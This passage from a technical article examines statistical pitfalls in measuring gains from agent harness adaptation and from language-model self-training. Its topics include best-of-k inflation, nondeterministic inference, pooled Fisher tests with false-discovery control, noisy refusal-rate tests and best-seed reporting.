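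The evidence on the second reason is mixed. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the harness with only a shell tool scored 69.7%, close to the 71.9% of OpenAI's Codex harness. But *Benchmarks as Software* reports that switching from Codex to another harness, Terminus 2, lowered the same model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget per task closed the gap, so the choice of harness seems to matter most when time is short.

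Wang and colleagues then turned to tasks with more room for improvement, unfamiliar rules and detailed feedback. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games in which the agent has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score for a completed level is

(human actions / agent actions)²

with a cap of 1.15, and later levels count for more. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a human therefore scores 25% on that level. Each method could take up to 2,000 actions in each of the 25 public games, and all of them started from a strong existing harness.

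| What the agent could change during a game | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the harness | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Memory only | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Memory, skills, tools and automatic rules | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Adapting the full harness added 34.2 points for Claude and 17.1 for GPT. The scores for individual games give standard errors of about 7 and 5 points, so both gains are much larger than chance differences between games would produce.

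One game shows how the gain can arise. GPT-5.6 Terra had to match small symbols but misread them in the images. With memory alone, it recorded long lists of failed guesses and had completed one of six levels after 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it made one that read the symbols directly from the pixels, and it finished all six levels in 256 actions.

The equal budget counts only actions in the game, not thinking or writing and running tools. Claude ran its own tools about 132 times per game. The result therefore shows that adaptation makes better use of game actions, but not necessarily of tokens or money. The baseline was sequential refinement with a fixed harness. Wang and colleagues did not test several fresh starts within the same 2,000 actions, although parallel sampling had been the best method on average on Terminal-Bench without tests.

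The adapted harness is part of the solution to one game, like the chosen reply in the shop's refund example, so the gain can be real without a test on held-out games. But the gain does not show that a harness written for one game would help in another, so a shared harness could still gain nothing on new Terminal-Bench tasks.

#### The best score along the run

Wang and colleagues compare the best score each method reached at any point in its run. This causes little bias in ARC-AGI-3, where a completed level is not a noisy measurement. The choice matters more in EdgeBench, where agents spend 12 hours writing programs that play strategy and management games. Harness adaptation raised the average best score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. The budget was stricter here, because time spent rewriting the harness counted towards the 12 hours.

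EdgeBench takes the highest score from the agent's submissions and from automatic checks every half hour, about 24 per run. If luck in the games gave each score an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 24 scores for an unchanged program would be about 5.8 points too high. Taking the highest score inflates both methods' results, but it favours whichever method submits more often or produces more variable programs.

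The EdgeBench gains are also less certain because they come from only five games. Adaptation did better in seven of the ten comparisons, and the standard error of the average gain is about 3 points for each model.

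## Measuring self-training against an unchanged model

In self-training, a model generates several solutions to each training problem, a filter keeps some of them, the model trains on those, and the process repeats. This is like best-of-N, except that the chosen samples change the model's weights, so a mistake by the filter can affect every later answer instead of just one.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, checked how much improvement the usual measurements report when a model has not trained at all. (This is a third group, separate from the Xu and colleagues who studied leaderboards and those who built SIREN.) They used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it for three rounds of 256 maths problems with each of three filters:

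- **STaR** keeps solutions whose final answer matches the answer key.
- **Majority-vote training** has no answer key. It samples eight solutions per problem and keeps one that agrees with the most common answer.
- **Distillation** keeps correct solutions written by a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. It is not self-training, but it shows how the measurements respond when the model learns from outside.

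In the runs tested on AIME, 70 to 81% of the majority answers were correct, so roughly a quarter of that method's training examples had wrong answers. The results below measure task accuracy, except those on refusals.

### Why "newly solved" is a best-of-many score

A rise in average accuracy can mean that a model solves new problems or that it more reliably solves problems it already solved sometimes. To separate the two, researchers count the problems that the untrained model never solves in k attempts but the trained model solves at least once. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) call the share of such problems the expansion rate. On problems that the starting model had failed 1,024 times, they report rates of 5 to 21% for four models trained by reinforcement learning and 59 and 66% for two distilled models. They describe a positive rate as an "unambiguous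 readout of genuine boundary expansion".

"Solved at least once" is the highest of k scores, each zero or one. If a model solves a problem 0.5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts is 1 − 0.995¹²⁸, or 47%. An evaluation will therefore often have no successes, and when that happens, the problem has a 47% chance of appearing newly solved in a second evaluation of the same model.

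When a model gets fewer attempts at each problem, a higher score is weaker evidence that training let it solve problems it could not solve before. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports that training raised the share of AIME problems solved within four attempts from 13.3% to 31.7%, and concludes that selecting among the untrained model's answers could not produce such a gain. But the score can also rise on problems the untrained model could already solve. If training raises the chance of solving a problem on each attempt from 5% to 20%, the chance of solving it within four attempts rises from 19% to 59%.

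A null run shows what expansion rate to expect when the model has not changed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise users of their benchmark to evaluate the starting model before training it. That evaluation would be a null run if it used fresh samples, but they report no expansion rate for an unchanged model.

### One answer per problem

In their null runs, Xu and colleagues evaluated the untrained model repeatedly and calculated every statistic as if it had been trained between evaluations. The simplest test used one answer per problem at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so the answers should be the same every time. But on 200 MATH-500 problems, the second evaluation showed 6 gains and 9 losses. For a trained model, this would have looked like evidence that training does more harm than good.

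The main cause is rounding. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers process requests in batches, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that sharing a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. If two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that choice. In one of the geometry problems, the two answers matched for the first 1,523 characters, but one ended with the correct result, 180, and the other with 120.

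Users can't control the batch size because it depends on how busy the server is. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Thinking Machines Lab, gives this as the main explanation for nondeterministic output (quoted in Willison, 2025). The effect of batch size is also erratic. In a test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B's answer changed from the 58th token onwards in a batch of 8 identical prompts, but not in batches of 32 or 128.

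When Xu and colleagues sent their requests one at a time, the number of changed verdicts fell from 16 to 4 out of 200. Long answers give small differences more chances to change the verdict. Hu and Tang found that up to 9.8% of verdicts on GSM8K changed between runs with the same instruction, compared with at most 1.5% on their classification tasks.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how to make answers repeatable by using routines whose results do not depend on batch size. But a single repeatable answer is still a poor measure of ability. The untrained Qwen model solved one problem in 89.8% of samples in both evaluations, yet the temperature-zero test recorded it as lost. Single answers sampled at random are no better. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between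 evaluation runs, and the most variation on small sets such as AIME 2024.

Xu and colleagues instead drew 128 samples per problem. They counted a problem as solved if at least 59% of the samples were correct and as unsolved if fewer than 41% were. A problem between those thresholds kept its previous status. On the same 200 problems, the null run then showed no gains and one loss.

### A threshold that looked clean

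To measure how many problems an unchanged model appears to newly solve, the null run evaluated the untrained model twice on 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026. In the first evaluation, the model failed 25 of them in all 128 attempts. In the second, it solved 7 of those 25, for an expansion rate of 28%. Each of the seven had exactly one correct answer in 128 attempts, so requiring two correct answers seemed to eliminate these false gains.

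That conclusion depended on a single comparison. The study contained eleven evaluations of the untrained model, mostly because every training run began with one. Pairing each evaluation as "before" with each of the other ten as "after" gives 110 comparisons.

| Correct answers required | First null run | All 110 comparisons | Highest single comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0% | 17.6% | 36.4% |
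| 2 | 0% | 5.8% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0% | 2.3% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0% | 0.3% | 4.0% |

When one correct answer was required, the expansion rate was 32.0% for STaR and 16.7 to 36.4% for majority-vote training, all within the range for an unchanged model. Distillation's rate was 54.5 to 66.7%, clearly above that range. When two correct answers were required, one majority-vote run had a rate of 4.8%, slightly below the unchanged model's overall rate.

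The 110 comparisons reuse the same eleven evaluations, so they contain much less information than 110 independent ones. When Xu and colleagues repeated the calculation with four evaluations, the rate for two correct answers ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four they used. They needed nine evaluations to keep the estimate within 2 percentage points of the full result.

### Testing each problem against a pooled baseline

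Xu and colleagues replaced the threshold with a statistical test for each problem:

1. Pool all eleven evaluations of the untrained model, which gives 1,408 answers per problem.
2. Compare the trained model's 128 answers with the pooled ones using Fisher's exact test. Its p-value is the chance that at least this many of the correct answers would fall among the trained model's 128 if both models were equally good.
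3. Sort the 60 p-values from smallest to largest, and give the one in position i a limit of 0.05 × i/60.
4. Find the last p-value that is within its limit, and count that problem and all those before it as improved.

Suppose the untrained model never solved a problem and the trained model solved it twice. If training made no difference, the chance that both correct answers would fall among the trained model's 128, out of 1,536 in total, is (128/1,536) × (127/1,535), or 0.7%. With one correct answer, the chance is 8.3%, so a single correct answer no longer counts as a gain. Pooling makes the test much more sensitive, since with only one evaluation as the baseline, detecting an improvement would take seven correct answers rather than two.

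Steps 3 and 4 control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false gains among problems counted as improved. Testing each problem separately at the 5% level would be too lenient. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) calculates that six independent tests have up to a 26% chance of at least one false positive when there are no real differences. For 60 tests, the figure is 95%.

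The new test needs a null run too. Xu and colleagues held out each evaluation of the untrained model in turn and tested it as if it came from a trained model. None of the eleven produced a false gain, but with so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as 24%.

### Results on the rarely solved problems

The untrained model solved 22 of the 60 AIME problems at most five times in 1,408 attempts. The table shows how many problems each method improved. For methods trained with several seeds, it lists the results in seed order.

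| Training | Change in accuracy (points) | Improved, all 60 | Improved, 22 rarely solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 19, 4, 4 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Majority vote as a reward | +1.6 | 12 | 1 |
| STaR | +1.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Distillation | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 36, 37, 33 | 10, 11, 8 |
| None (eleven null runs) | – | 0 | 0 |

The second row is a reinforcement-learning version that also makes the model less likely to repeat solutions that lose the vote.

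The limits in step 3 are looser for a method that improves many problems, which could favour distillation. But under a stricter rule with the same limit for every method, distillation still improved 6 or 7 of the rarely solved problems, while self-training improved 0 to 2.

This is good evidence that distillation helped with problems the model could rarely solve, but not that it taught the model to solve problems it never could. On the ten problems the untrained model never solved, distillation improved results on five across its three seeds, and the self-training methods together improved results on two. That difference could easily be chance. The methods had similar numbers of training examples but unequal compute, because distillation used a much larger model to write its solutions.

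These results also don't rule out that self-training can produce new abilities. Training ran for only three rounds, on problems far easier than AIME's.

### Real losses and errors that a null run misses

Self-training also made the model worse on some problems. On a separate set of 1,163 problems that the untrained model solved about half the time, STaR lost 106 problems and majority-vote training lost 88, compared with a median of 8 for null runs with the same number of evaluations. STaR's average accuracy still rose by 5.6 points because it gained 149 problems. In one problem, the model had to count the ones and zeros in the binary form of 199. It was right in 104 of 128 attempts before majority-vote training and in 8 afterwards.

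A null run detects only errors that occur when nothing has changed. On the same set, distillation seemed the most harmful method, with 177 losses and 161 gains, but the scorer marked unfinished answers wrong. The model had picked up its teacher's wordy style, and after one round 65% of its answers hit the length limit, up from 17%. Among finished answers, accuracy rose from 66% to 85% over the whole training, though this may overstate the improvement because easier problems tend to have shorter answers.

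A null run can also miss a starting score that is consistently too low. If an unsuitable prompt lowers the starting score, an unchanged model gets the same low score twice and the null run shows no gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardised evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when measured correctly.

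### A false drop in refusals

Xu and colleagues also tested an alignment outcome, whether self-training makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. With 10 prompts, the refusal rate fell by 10 points during STaR training, equivalent to one prompt going from always refused to never refused. They then ran the test three times on the same saved models, using 50 prompts with four responses each, and measured drops of 5.0, 1.0 and 0.5 points for STaR.

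For majority-vote training, the drops were 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points. The 11.5-point drop was statistically significant, so a team that ran only that test could have reported a safety problem. Responses to the same prompt tend to be alike, so 200 responses to 50 prompts contain less information than 200 independent ones. The test could not reliably detect drops smaller than about 9 to 12 points.

Xu and colleagues conclude that any change is smaller than about 11 points. But their test doesn't rule out larger changes, because the 95% interval for the significant drop extends to 19.6 points. The 11-point figure is closer to the smallest change the test can detect, and detecting a smaller one would take several times as many prompts.

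Refusals vary even without training. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four models, five times at each temperature. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. At temperature zero, the label changed between runs for 5 to 12% of prompts, with Qwen3-8B at the top of that range. Some of these changes came from the judge rather than the model. Copyright requests were by far the least stable and self-harm requests the most stable, so the choice of prompts affects how noisy a small test is.

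### The best of three training seeds

A training seed sets the random starting values of the trained weights and the order of the examples. Xu and colleagues ran both self-training methods with three seeds and compared the results on the same 175 of the 1,163 problems.

| Method and seed | Gained | Lost | Losses per gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, seed 0 | 27 | 19 | 0.70 |
| STaR, seed 1 | 23 | 17 | 0.74 |
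| STaR, seed 2 | 22 | 10 | 0.45 |
| Majority vote, seed 0 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 |
| Majority vote, seed 1 | 19 | 29 | 1.53 |
| Majority vote, seed 2 | 18 | 24 | 1.33 |

Over all three seeds, majority-vote training lost 64 problems and gained 57, or 1.12 losses per gain. If researchers reported only the best seed, it would appear to gain almost two problems for each one it lost. STaR's ratio of losses to gains would change less, from 0.64 over all seeds to 0.45 for the best one.

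Majority-vote training changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points across three seeds, so the best seed shows a gain of 4 points although the average is close to zero. The standard deviation between these runs is about 3.5 points, so the best of three runs of a method with no average effect would typically show a gain of about 3 points (0.85 × 3.5).

Reporting only the best of three training runs makes a method look better than it is, because someone who repeats the training with a new seed should expect an average result. Rescoring the best model on new problems would not correct this. With 128 samples per problem, there is little measurement noise, so the best run probably did produce a better model, and a team could reasonably deploy it. Reporting the results for every seed would correct the overstatement, as would giving the baseline method three runs too and comparing the best of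 each.

How much reporting the best seed inflates a score depends on the training method. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured this inflation on 1,965 datasets using AUC, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a classifier ranks examples. For random forests, which use randomness in training, reporting the best seed inflated AUC by 0.012 with 5 seeds and 0.026 with 100. Logistic regression showed no inflation because its result did not depend on the seed.

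*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that picking the best of many random seeds could make an older language model competitive with newer ones on some datasets. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents try to improve language models, most standard deviations across three seeds were 1 to 3 points, but one reached 6.9. Some methods are much steadier. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) reports standard deviations of at most 1.2 points, well below its gains.

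*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) uses the spread between training runs that differ only in their seed as its null run. This spread was about twice as large as the usual error bar, which covers only the choice of test questions. Some of the differences the researchers had previously reported between training recipes were therefore too small to distinguish from a change of seed.
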